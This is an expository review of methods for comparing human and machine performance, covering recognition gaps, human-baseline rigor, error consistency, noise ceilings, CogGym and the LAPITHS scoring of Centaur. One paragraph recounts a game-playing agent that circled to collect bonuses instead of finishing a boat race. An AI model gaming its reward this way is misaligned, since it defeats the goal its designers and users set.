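Identical conditions are sometimes unfair. Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults. Using money for all three would make the conditions identical but ruin the experiment, because money doesn't motivate rats. Firestone argues that people and machines may likewise need different materials, and the best example is a dispute about how little of a picture each needs to recognize it.

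In 2016, Ullman and colleagues took pictures of familiar things and cropped them or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition fell suddenly. Most people could recognize an airplane from a small patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but not from slightly less of the picture. The researchers called the size of this drop the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognize one crop and 20% recognize the next smaller one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

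The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer-vision programs given the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on precise arrangements of features and uses processes critical for recognition that the programs lack.

But the researchers had found the crops by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search with a network called BagNet-33 in place of the people:

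1. The program shows the network the whole picture and checks that it gives the correct answer a probability above 50%.
2. It produces several new versions, each a little smaller or less sharp.
3. It keeps the version that the network recognizes best and repeats the process from there.
4. It stops when the network gives the correct answer less than 50% on every new version.

The gap is the drop in probability from the last recognizable version of a picture to the best version that was not recognized. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. The network's average gap was 0.99 on the pictures from the original study, and it was also large on a set of ImageNet photographs. The human gap had been five times as large as the machines' when both were tested on crops chosen for people, but with crops chosen for the network, the machine's gap was at least as large as the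 human one.

The search procedure explains much of this. It stops where the viewer guiding it goes from recognizing the object to not recognizing it, so that viewer must show some gap. A different viewer may have stopped recognizing the object several steps earlier, or may still recognize it after the last step, and in both cases the measured gap is close to zero. When another team used a network to select the crops, people had the small gap instead. By the 2016 study's reasoning, this would absurdly mean that people lack processes critical for recognition.

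However, the figures of 0.71 and 0.99 don't show that networks are more sensitive than people. The human figure is a share of people, who probably lose sight of the object at slightly different points, which smooths the average drop. The machine figure is the probability from a single network, which was not one of the programs in the original study. One difference remains in the fairer test, because people and networks need different crops and so must rely on different details.

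### Five checks for a comparison

The crop study is one of three cases that Funke and colleagues use to illustrate a checklist:

- Isolate the property under study. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so researchers should change one thing at a time or state what else could explain the result.
- Align the conditions, as with the crops. Where that is impossible, describe the difference and allow for it in the analysis.
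- Distinguish necessary from sufficient mechanisms. One network reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to turn. In people the illusion depends on blinks or tiny eye movements, which the network doesn't have, so the network must have arrived at it in another way.
- Test how far the finding generalizes. An explanation that holds for one set of pictures may fail on another.
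- Resist human bias. Researchers easily assume that the human way of solving a task is the only way.

Their second case shows the last three checks in practice. Each picture contained an outline made of straight lines, plus a few stray lines, and the task was to tell whether the outline was closed. People were right 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network trained further on these pictures, scored 99.95%. On their own, these scores suggest that the network had learned what a closed shape is and was better than people at spotting one.

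Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 new kinds of picture without retraining it. It did well with curved outlines and extra corners, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed color or thickness. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The network's 99.95% was accurate for the original kind of picture but did not reliably predict how it would do on others.

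The researchers also trained BagNet-33, which can only process squares of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to contain a whole outline. It still scored nearly 90%. The stray lines in the training pictures were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end showed that an outline was open. Nobody had intended this clue, and people would be unlikely to look for it. ResNet-50 apparently didn't depend on it much, because it did well on pictures where the clue no longer worked, but how it solved the task remains unclear.

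In the remaining case, the machines seemed to fail even when the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and the networks stayed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone checked this result against his three proposals. Poor eyesight couldn't explain why people did better, both sides had the same two answers to choose from, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. He concluded that the difference between people and these networks was real.

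However, those networks had no more than six layers. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, a much deeper network that had already learned from photographs, and it reached high accuracy on these problems with 28,000 examples. The small networks had really failed, but others were wrong to treat that failure as evidence about feedforward networks in general. Funke and colleagues overturned this broader claim by using a different network, not by making the test fairer.

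ResNet-50 still needed thousands of times as many examples as people did. With only 1,000 training examples, it did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about position. Funke and colleagues reply that people already have a lifetime of practice at comparing things, so results from small training sets can't show whether people or the model are better equipped for the task.

### Collecting a sound human baseline

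A reliable comparison also needs a carefully measured human score, and many published ones are poor. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models and concluded that current methods lack the rigor and documentation that reliable comparisons require.

Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced tests of AI models on questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human evaluation, and another 28 included a human score but not the number of people it was based on. One report listed a time limit, and one listed the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but readers can't check that from the reports.

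The claim being tested should determine who provides the human baseline. A claim that a model reads X-rays "as well as a doctor" needs a baseline from doctors, probably ones who read X-rays every day. Cowley and colleagues, in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise against using members of the research team, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. The ImageNet study by Shankar and colleagues deliberately used members of its research team. Its scores show what very well-prepared people can do, and an ordinary volunteer would score much lower.

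Small groups give imprecise scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for the average is roughly

margin = 1.96 × 10/√(number of people)

This gives about 9 points with 5 people, 4 points with 20 and 2 points with 100. So a model that beats the average of 20 people by 3 points may not be ahead.

The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Suppose five people each get 70% of the questions right and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them will be right 84% of the time. "Human accuracy" could mean either figure, so a model that scores 78% would be more accurate than each person but less accurate than the vote.

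People need to understand the task before the test starts. A small pilot study shows whether the instructions are clear, how long the task takes and whether it is too tiring. If the model sees worked examples in its prompt, people should normally get worked examples too. The second ImageNet annotator had too little practice and often overlooked the correct category in a list of 1,000.

Pay and attention also affect the score. Online platforms often pay per task, so a payment that looks generous can be a very low hourly rate if the task is slow. Cowley and colleagues timed pilot participants and set pay at about $15 an hour. They also mixed in very easy trials and attention checks, which reveal who is clicking at random. Researchers should decide in advance how many failed checks will exclude someone, because otherwise they could remove low scorers until the average looks right.

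Whether a study should limit fatigue depends on what it is measuring. If it asks whether people can learn a new category from one picture, short sessions with breaks are fairer. If the real job is to watch security footage for eight hours, a person's drop in accuracy in the seventh hour belongs in the score.

The tools people are allowed to use can matter more than anything else on this list. V\*, a test about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues gave people 96 of its questions, with the question shown first and no time limit, they scored 60.6%. Each question had only two options, so by the guessing formula they knew about a fifth of the answers. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in, so many of the details were probably too small to see. Kang and colleagues didn't test zoom, but they recommend allowing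 it on such tests or labeling the human score as limited by the display. For image questions in general, they recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like, because this is closest to how most current models take the test.

### A worked example of a baseline

Cowley and colleagues applied their own advice to a study of learning from a single example. People saw five pictures of each of five kinds of object and one picture of a sixth kind, then had to say which kind each new object belonged to. The researchers made three changes to keep other abilities from affecting the result. They used computer-generated nonsense objects so that nobody could draw on past experience. They labeled the kinds with letters so that names would give no hints. They kept blurred reminders of all six kinds on the screen so that people wouldn't have to remember them.

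After quality checks, 134 people remained, and 50 of them answered each trial. The researchers compared them with a network that stored every example and classified a new picture by finding the stored examples most like it.

| | Five examples, easy | Five examples, hard | One example, easy | One example, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6% | 71.9% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Network | 92.7% | 79.6% | 54.4% | 36.7% |

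People did about as well with one example as with five, while the network scored around 40 points lower with one. But on hard trials with five examples, the network beat people by almost 8 points, which a single average would have hidden.

The network probably collapsed because the new kind was easily outvoted. The network looked for similar stored pictures, and it had only one of the new kind but five of each of the others. Cowley and colleagues also blame the way the network handled this imbalance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether networks in general can learn from one example.

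The human scores also have a weakness, because some people may have compared each new object directly with the blurred pictures, even though they were told to use the pictures only as reminders. For those people, the test measured picture matching instead of learning, and one example is about as good as five for matching.

Readers would know none of this if the researchers had published only two percentages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If the human and model scores are different kinds of summary, such as a best score and an average, researchers must justify the difference. If they report no human baseline, they must explain why a comparison would have been inappropriate or impractical.

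### When to leave the scores alone

An employer or a hospital that wants to know whether a person or a model does a job better can use the raw score, without correcting for learning or experience, because both will use whatever they have learned when they do the work. But the test should still resemble the job. Radiologists can zoom in on a scan, so a test without zoom would underrate them. If they have three minutes per scan at work, they should have three minutes in the test.

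Accuracy alone also can't settle who should do the work. Suppose that a person gets 95% of cases right at $5 per case and a model gets 90% right at 10 cents. The expected cost of a case is

cost of the work + (share of mistakes × cost of a mistake)

If a mistake costs $50, the person costs $7.50 per case and the model $5.10. If a mistake costs $200, the person costs $15 and the model $20.10. The model is cheaper in the first situation and the person in the second, even though their accuracy scores haven't changed. Speed can also change which is the better choice when a late answer is worth less.

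Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an extreme case. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a set of colored-grid puzzles, at a computing cost of close to $5,000 per puzzle. At the $15 an hour that Cowley and colleagues paid, that would buy about 333 hours of a person's time. The price is two years old and doesn't show what such accuracy costs now, but the 87.5% score was of little use to an employer who didn't know the price.

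Matching can cause problems even when the question is about minds rather than jobs. Giving people the digit-span list on paper would put them on equal terms with a language model, but the test would no longer measure memory. Rafiei and colleagues equalized accuracy so they could compare errors and response times, which meant they could not ask who was more accurate. In Hu and Lewis's study, human-style practice made a language model less accurate.

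Cowley and colleagues were right to use blurred reminders to relieve people of the memory load, because they wanted to study how people generalize from examples. The same reminders would have defeated the purpose of WorM, which tests working memory.

### Inflated humans and excused machines

Critics of AI often compare a machine's actual behavior with that of an idealized person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias anthropofabulation: treating the human way of doing something as the standard and exaggerating how well people meet it. He takes the term from his work on animal research, where some experimenters tested children on a parent's lap and chimpanzees behind plexiglass with a stranger, then attributed the difference in performance to intelligence.

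Buckner's main example for accuracy is the complaint that networks need far more training data than people. At ten images per second, an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy receives 6,000 different views of it, and the brain may replay them during sleep. Buckner therefore estimates that the infant receives tens of thousands of training examples from what people would ordinarily count as one.

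This is a good reason to distrust the claim that children learn from a single example, but it doesn't eliminate the gap. Most of those views are nearly identical, and if replays count for the infant, repeated passes through the training set must count for the network. The argument also works less well outside vision. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played over 100 million games against itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, so he would have had to replay each one at least 2,000 times to match that total.

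Buckner finds the same double standard in complaints that machines exploit their scoring systems. A program trained to play a boat-racing game went around in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race, which critics took as a sign that it didn't understand the game. But human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points, and we say that the designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players misunderstood the game.

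Inflated expectations can also enter a study as numbers, as when the BabyZWM paper assumed near-perfect human scores. Even a measured score, such as the published one for V\*, can mislead readers who think people would achieve it under any conditions. The remedy is to measure people and state the conditions.

The opposite danger is that defenders of a model will blame the test for every failure. Appeals to competence make this easier because people can define competence in different ways, as Buckner concedes. He worries mostly about critics, who can declare that a machine hasn't "really" learned and set a stricter standard whenever it meets the old one. But a defender can just as easily define the competence so narrowly that the model always has it.

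Psychologists have faced the same temptation with infants. Mitchell's essay recounts a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down. The infants reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helpful scene. When the team moved the bouncing to the unhelpful scene, infants chose the unhelpful puppet instead. The original study's first author disputed this with new experiments, and a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

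The generous reading of the infants' behavior was reasonable, and it produced a prediction that others could test. Excuses for a model should meet the same standard. Someone who blames a failure on small pictures should predict beforehand how much the score should rise with larger pictures, and accept the failure if it doesn't. Likewise, if boredom explains a low human score, better pay or shorter sessions should raise it.

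How much matching a study needs depends on which question it asks.

| Question | What to match | What to leave alone | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the job better now? | The cases, tools, deadlines and scoring of the real job | How each side learned, and from what | Time and cost per case, and who the people were |
| Does the model work like a human mind? | What each side can perceive, the answers it can give and the timing of the task | Limits that belong to the ability under test, such as memory capacity in a memory test | Results under several conditions, and every remaining difference between the two tests |
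| Who learns better from the same experience? | The amount, kind and order of the material, the feedback and, as far as possible, what each side already knows | The learning rule and the design of the brain or network, which are part of the learner | Accuracy after several amounts of training |

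## Measures that compare patterns and errors instead of levels

Some differences between humans and networks remain however carefully researchers match a test, because they cannot give a network the experience of a human childhood. Instead of the level of accuracy, researchers can compare other things, such as how accuracy changes between conditions, which trials humans and models get wrong, or how each works towards an answer. These measures remove some distortions but introduce a few others.

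### WorM's two scores

Sikarwar and Zhang summarize how closely each network matches people with two numbers, both calculated as

score = |(*M* − *H*)/*H*|

where *M* stands for the network and *H* for people. In the slope difference score, *M* and *H* are the slopes of the straight lines that best fit accuracy as the task changes, for instance as the number of items grows. In the average accuracy difference score, they are average accuracies across the conditions. A perfect match gives 0. If people lose 4 percentage points with each added item and a network loses 3, the slope score is |(−3 + 4)/−4|, or 0.25.

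In change detection, a network that scores 100% with any number of bars has a slope of 0. Its slope score is |(0 − *H*)/*H*|, which equals 1 whatever the human slope *H* is. Eleven of the twelve networks have a slope score of about 1 on this task, and their average accuracy score is 0.110. If (1 − *H*)/*H* = 0.110, where *H* is now the human average accuracy, then *H* is 1/1.11, or about 90%. So the networks were about ten points more accurate than people on a test that was too easy for them. A slope score of 1 makes them look completely unlike people, but with enough bars the same networks might have declined just as people do.

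A network that fails a task can get the same slope score as one that masters it. In WorM's complex span task, the subject memorizes patterns or movements and does small distracting tasks in between. Almost all the networks did badly no matter how many distracting tasks there were, so their curves were nearly flat, as they would be for a network that always did well.

| Task | Network | Slope score | Average accuracy score |
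|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection | Eleven of twelve networks | about 1 | 0.110 |
| Change detection | Plain recurrent, 1,024 numbers | 0.799 | 0.154 |
| Complex span | Plain recurrent, 96 numbers | 0.995 | 0.754 |
| Marker updating | Plain recurrent, 1,024 numbers | 0.006 | 0.310 |

In change detection, the network in the second row is the exception. Its average accuracy score of 0.154 must mean that it did worse than people, because doing better by that much would put it above 100%. Its average accuracy was about 76%. The least accurate network therefore has the most human-like slope, perhaps only because no other network had room to decline.

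In the last row, the network's accuracy fell at almost exactly the human rate as the number of squares grew, although its average was 31% away from the human average. The slope score shows this similarity, which a comparison of averages alone would not show.

Dividing by the human slope exaggerates small differences between networks when that slope is close to zero. Suppose people lose 0.2 points per condition, one network loses 0.3 and another loses 0.8. Their slope scores are 0.5 and 3, although the networks differ by only half a point per condition, which could easily be due to chance. This may be why the scores for the retention-interval effect range from 0.32 to 3.02. Human accuracy in that task varied little, so the human slope was probably small.

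A network with the right pattern can also score worse than one with no pattern at all. Sikarwar and Zhang's main example of human-like behavior is a gated network with 256 numbers in its state, which recalls the start of a list better than the middle. Its slope score for this effect is 6.46. If its curve slopes the same way as the human one, as they report, it must be about seven and a half times as steep. A network that recalled every position equally well would score 1 and seem much closer to people. Sikarwar and Zhang also tested whether the network recalls early items better because the first item shapes how it stores the later ones, and found that this was not the reason. The cause is still unknown, so the shared pattern is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

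Researchers can easily address some of these problems by choosing a task difficulty that keeps both humans and models below the ceiling and above chance, and by reporting the two slopes with their margins of error next to the ratio. The curve-fit error that Subramanian and colleagues used for speed and accuracy avoids dividing by a slope, but it counts a difference in level as a mismatch.

A slope removes any advantage that is the same in every condition. If 86,400 practice trials had raised a network's accuracy by ten points in each condition, its slope would be unchanged. But practice rarely helps every condition equally, and WorM's networks practiced long lists as often as short ones, which may have flattened their curves. The slope score therefore reduces the effect of different training but doesn't remove it.

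Comparing slopes avoids converting model steps to seconds only when the conditions don't involve time. It works for slopes across list lengths, for example, but slopes across delays still need the conversion. Comparing slopes also doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because a difference between two slopes could come from the rule, the architecture or the training data.

### Error consistency

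Two students who both score 90% may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to tell these cases apart. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a trial if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

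expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Two observers who are each right on 90% of trials would, by chance, both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same trials.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. In the example, it is as if the second observer copied a third of the answers and worked out the rest independently.

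Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks that had sorted the same altered pictures into 16 categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The results below are for 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflict.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
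| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a recurrent network that its developers had presented as the best model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. Its errors were no closer to human errors than those of the feedforward ResNet-50, and the two networks made nearly the same errors. On another set of pictures, two networks with very different designs, one with 18 layers and one with 121, reached a κ of 0.793. All of these networks had learned from ImageNet with back-propagation. Either the shared photographs or the shared learning rule could have made their errors so similar, and κ can't be used to determine which.

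These values are now mainly of historical interest. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. In Kang and colleagues' study of questions about images, the best combinations of model and viewing condition reached about 0.4.

Kang and colleagues also measured how well each person agreed with the rest of the group. Agreement was 0.63 and 0.51 in the two conditions without a time limit, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the models' lower figures in those conditions. In the two conditions with a brief view, agreement was only 0.37 and 0.39, probably because hurried people guess more and random guesses produce errors on different trials. A κ of 0.4 is therefore well below human agreement in one condition and about equal to it in another, so viewing time still matters when researchers compare errors instead of levels.

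#### What limits kappa

The formula subtracts the agreement that two accuracies produce by chance, but κ still depends on those accuracies. Suppose that a person is right on 95% of trials and a network on 60%. Their errors overlap most if the network fails on every trial that the person fails on. They then agree on 65% of trials, compared with 59% by chance, so the highest possible κ is (0.65 − 0.59)/0.41, or about 0.15. If exactly one of the two makes no errors, κ is always 0.

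On Geirhos's silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which caps κ at about 0.56 between a typical person and a typical network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy account for at least part of the low consistency between people and models, and may also explain why models trained on richer data seem more human. Such models are more accurate on distorted pictures, which brings them closer to the human level and raises the highest κ they can reach. Richer training data can therefore increase κ even if the model's way of seeing hasn't become more human.

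Chance also affects κ more than most researchers acknowledge. Klein and colleagues estimated its effect by bootstrapping. A computer draws 400 trials at random from a 400-trial experiment, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. In simulations with 400 trials, that range was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark from 2021.

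Klein and colleagues then reanalyzed that benchmark, which compares 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered image. Its main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, held up because averaging over so many images narrows the range. But every network's range overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks resemble the brain and human behavior, any of the top ten could have been second best at making the same errors as people. A slightly higher κ for a new network is therefore often not evidence that its errors are more like people's. They recommend using at least 1,000 trials and keeping accuracy around 75%, and never above 90%.

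Even a high and reliable κ has two limitations. First, it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, so a person who calls a cat a dog counts as agreeing with a network that calls it a truck. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) addresses this with a second measure, the share of pictures on which a model gives the same answer as most people, whether right or wrong. Second, different methods can produce identical answers. Geirhos and his colleagues give the example of two computer programs that sort a list in different ways and always produce the same result. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy.

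Error consistency reduces the influence of anything that only raises or lowers accuracy, including some effects of practice. It doesn't remove the other effects of the input diet, because a network that has learned to rely on backgrounds will fail on different pictures from a person. Controlled experiments, like those on visual diets, are needed to tell whether the data, the learning rule or the time limit is responsible for a low κ.

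### How good could a perfect model look?

The noise ceiling is the best fit any model could reach. To estimate it, researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, average each half's answers to every item, and correlate the two sets of averages.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) did this with ratings of the emotions that pictures evoke. For arousal (how excited or calm a picture makes people feel), the two halves correlated at 0.69 on one set of pictures, and the comparable figure for another set was 0.85. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached only 56% to 68% of the ceiling for arousal, but 98% or more for joy, sadness, disgust and pleasantness. Noise explains part of the model's weak correlation with human arousal ratings, but a real difference remains.

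There are several ways to calculate the ceiling, and they give quite different results. Take a correlation of 0.69 between halves:

- Some researchers use 0.69 itself.
- Each half contains only half the people, and a larger group gives steadier averages. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates the reliability of the whole group's averages at 0.82.
- A perfect model would have no noise of its own, so its correlation with the noisy human averages should be the square root of that reliability, or 0.90.

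A model that correlates with people at 0.45 has reached 65% of the first ceiling but only 50% of the last. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root, then lowers the ceiling further because the same network gives somewhat different answers each time researchers train it. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) shows the model's raw correlation beside the human one without dividing, which is often clearer.

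### CogGym

*CogGym*, released in September 2026, is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 50 models and 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for an accident or where a falling block will land.

For each experiment, an AI agent writes a single specification containing the instructions, the trials and the possible responses. A researcher compares it with the original study and sends it back until the two match, which takes about an hour on average. Software then turns the same specification into a web page for people and a prompt for models. This prevents the mismatches that arise when someone rewrites a human test for a model by hand. For example, CogBattery's text version of digit span left the digits in view.

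The main measure is *R*², the squared correlation between the average human and model responses. It is the share of the variation in human responses that a model accounts for.

| Material | Best model's *R*² | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures come from the 179 experiments with enough individual data. They may be somewhat too high because both halves of each split come from the same study, with the same recruitment and in the same year. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new averages matched the old ones with an *R*² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. This gap between model and people is still large, but smaller than the one in the table.

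The limited data don't support the explanation that the models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 experiments had reported accuracy, and on these people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also matched people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Most of the other experiments have no correct answer, so neither people nor models could be more accurate on them.

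*R*² also doesn't measure differences in level. A model that rated every act 20 points more blameworthy than people do would still get a perfect 1. A second measure in *CogGym* therefore compares the full distributions of responses, with 0 meaning they are identical. The best models scored 0.10 on text, 0.15 on images and 0.25 on video, while two halves of the human group differ by 0.05 to 0.07. The researchers had to ask the models to describe how responses would be distributed, because a model's answers hardly vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

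The shared specification removes many accidental differences between the two tests, but it does little about differences in time, learning or experience. The study doesn't cover response times, so a judgment that takes people ten seconds counts the same as one that takes them half a second. Every model learned by back-propagation, and the noise ceiling only corrects for variation among people. The researchers also checked whether the models' training data included descriptions of the experiments. Gemini could identify the original paper from the experiment's materials in 29 of 175 cases, but more accurate identification wasn't associated with a significantly better match to the human data. Memorized results therefore probably don't explain the scores, but the much larger difference between learning from text and learning from lived experience remains.

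### Telling people from agents by how they work

When a human and an AI model get the same score, the way they reached it may still show which is which. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested this with 30 tasks, each lasting less than a minute. They compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

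For each task, the researchers recorded an overall score and several features of the process taken from earlier psychological research. In digit span, these features included how quickly accuracy fell as the lists grew, how often someone swapped two digits, and whether the first or last digits were easier. In a card game, they included how often a player stayed with a deck after a win. In a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, they included the order in which someone clicked the tiles.

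People and agents had statistically indistinguishable scores on 13 of the tasks. The researchers trained a classifier for each task to tell the two groups apart and measured its success by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tasks | AUC from scores alone | AUC from process features |
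|---|---|---|
| 13 with matching scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Equal scores clearly didn't mean equal behavior, but not all the features show how a mind works. An agent received a screenshot and returned instructions, such as a target's coordinates, and a separate program did the clicking, so features like click precision may reflect this setup more than the model's reasoning. Each person's features are also rough estimates because they come from at most ten trials per task, although a classifier can still detect differences between groups.

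A difference in timing also remains, because the agents received separate screenshots while people saw continuous motion. Many of the tasks on which agents did worse involved moving images, such as judging which way a figure made of dots is walking. Rmus and colleagues attribute the gap on these tasks to the screenshots and expect it to shrink as models get better at handling continuous video.

In a further experiment, Rmus and colleagues took three tasks that could be put into text and measured how far each model's features were from the human ones, in units of the typical spread within a group. The three agents were 1.07 to 1.65 units away. Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than 10 million human choices from psychology experiments, was 0.44 away. Models that Rmus and colleagues trained directly to reproduce the human features got as close as 0.22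 on average. All of these models learn by back-propagation, so a different learning rule can't explain why Centaur and the directly trained models were closer to people. Training on human behavior is the more likely cause.

That closeness was mostly limited to the training task. A classifier mistook 66% of the specially trained models' runs for human on that task, but only 20% on a different one. Process features can therefore show a difference that isn't visible in accuracy scores, but once a model has trained on them, a match is poor evidence that it works like a person.

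### Putting accuracy, errors and time into one score

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's resemblance to people as a sign of human-like thinking. Their framework, named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth, combines three kinds of evidence into a "performance match":

performance match = *αA* + *βE* + *γT*

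The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* add up to 1 and are equal unless there is a reason to favor one part. The parts are:

- Accuracy: *A* = 1/(1 + |average difference|), where the difference is the model's accuracy minus the human accuracy on each test.
- Errors: *E* is the share of tests on which the model reproduces the typical human pattern of errors, leaving out tests without data on errors.
- Time: *T* = 1/(1 + |model time − human time|/human time), averaged over the tests.

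Requiring all three is sensible, since a model that matches people on accuracy may fail on the other two, but the formulas are less convincing. The accuracy part averages the differences before removing their signs, so a model that is 30 points better than people on one test and 30 points worse on another gets a perfect 1. This part also can't fall below 0.5, even for a model that gets everything wrong where people get everything right. The error part reduces a whole pattern to yes or no, which discards most of what error consistency measures.

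The time part penalizes models much more for being slower than people than for being faster. If people take 2 seconds, a model that takes 20 seconds gets 0.1, while one that takes 0.2 seconds gets 0.53. No model can drop below 0.5 by being too fast. Running the same model on a faster computer would also change its score.

Da Pelo and colleagues ran into this last problem when they scored Centaur on the two-step task. People choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to the same planet, and then one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. The odds of getting treasure change slowly. Centaur's computing time depends on the hardware and not on how hard a choice is for people, so the researchers left time out. The choices also have no fixed right answers, so instead of measuring accuracy, they compared how well Centaur and a standard psychological model predicted what people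 chose. Centaur scored 0.93 on this comparison and 1 on errors, for a performance match of 0.96.

The framework also includes a structural score, which is the only measure discussed here that takes the learning rule into account. For the two-step task, it asks whether a model has four features that psychologists attribute to people:

| Feature | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updates itself a little after each outcome | 1/3 | No |
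| Plans with an explicit model of where each choice leads | 1/3 | No |
| Retains information until the outcome | 1/6 | Yes |
| Has a limited memory | 1/6 | No |

Centaur fails the first requirement because it learned by back-propagation from batches of trials and its weights stay fixed during the task. Its structural score is 0.17. Da Pelo and colleagues combine this score, which counts for half of the total, with the performance match and a score of 0.37 for the range of abilities Centaur covers. The total, which they call "cognitive plausibility," is 0.42. Raising or lowering the weights of the three scores by 30% gives totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

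Centaur's zero for learning is debatable. Its prompt contains the full history of the session, and it may learn from that in context. Someone who accepts this as a counterpart to human learning could give it at least partial credit, which would raise the overall score. Either way, the structural score shows that the learning rules differ but doesn't estimate how much the difference affects behavior.

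Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur could fit human choices without any special resemblance to people. They gave ordinary language models a description of the task's rewards and measured how well the models predicted the choices. Lower scores are better on this measure, and guessing scores 0.69. The best ordinary model scored 0.54, and Centaur scored 0.51. But when the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. The ordinary models had apparently relied on information that a person wouldn't have had before choosing, which weakens the comparison.

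However, the objection to Centaur's performance match doesn't depend on that experiment. Centaur was trained to predict human choices, including choices in versions of this task, so we should expect a close match. Its training data raised the score, and the performance match doesn't correct for that.
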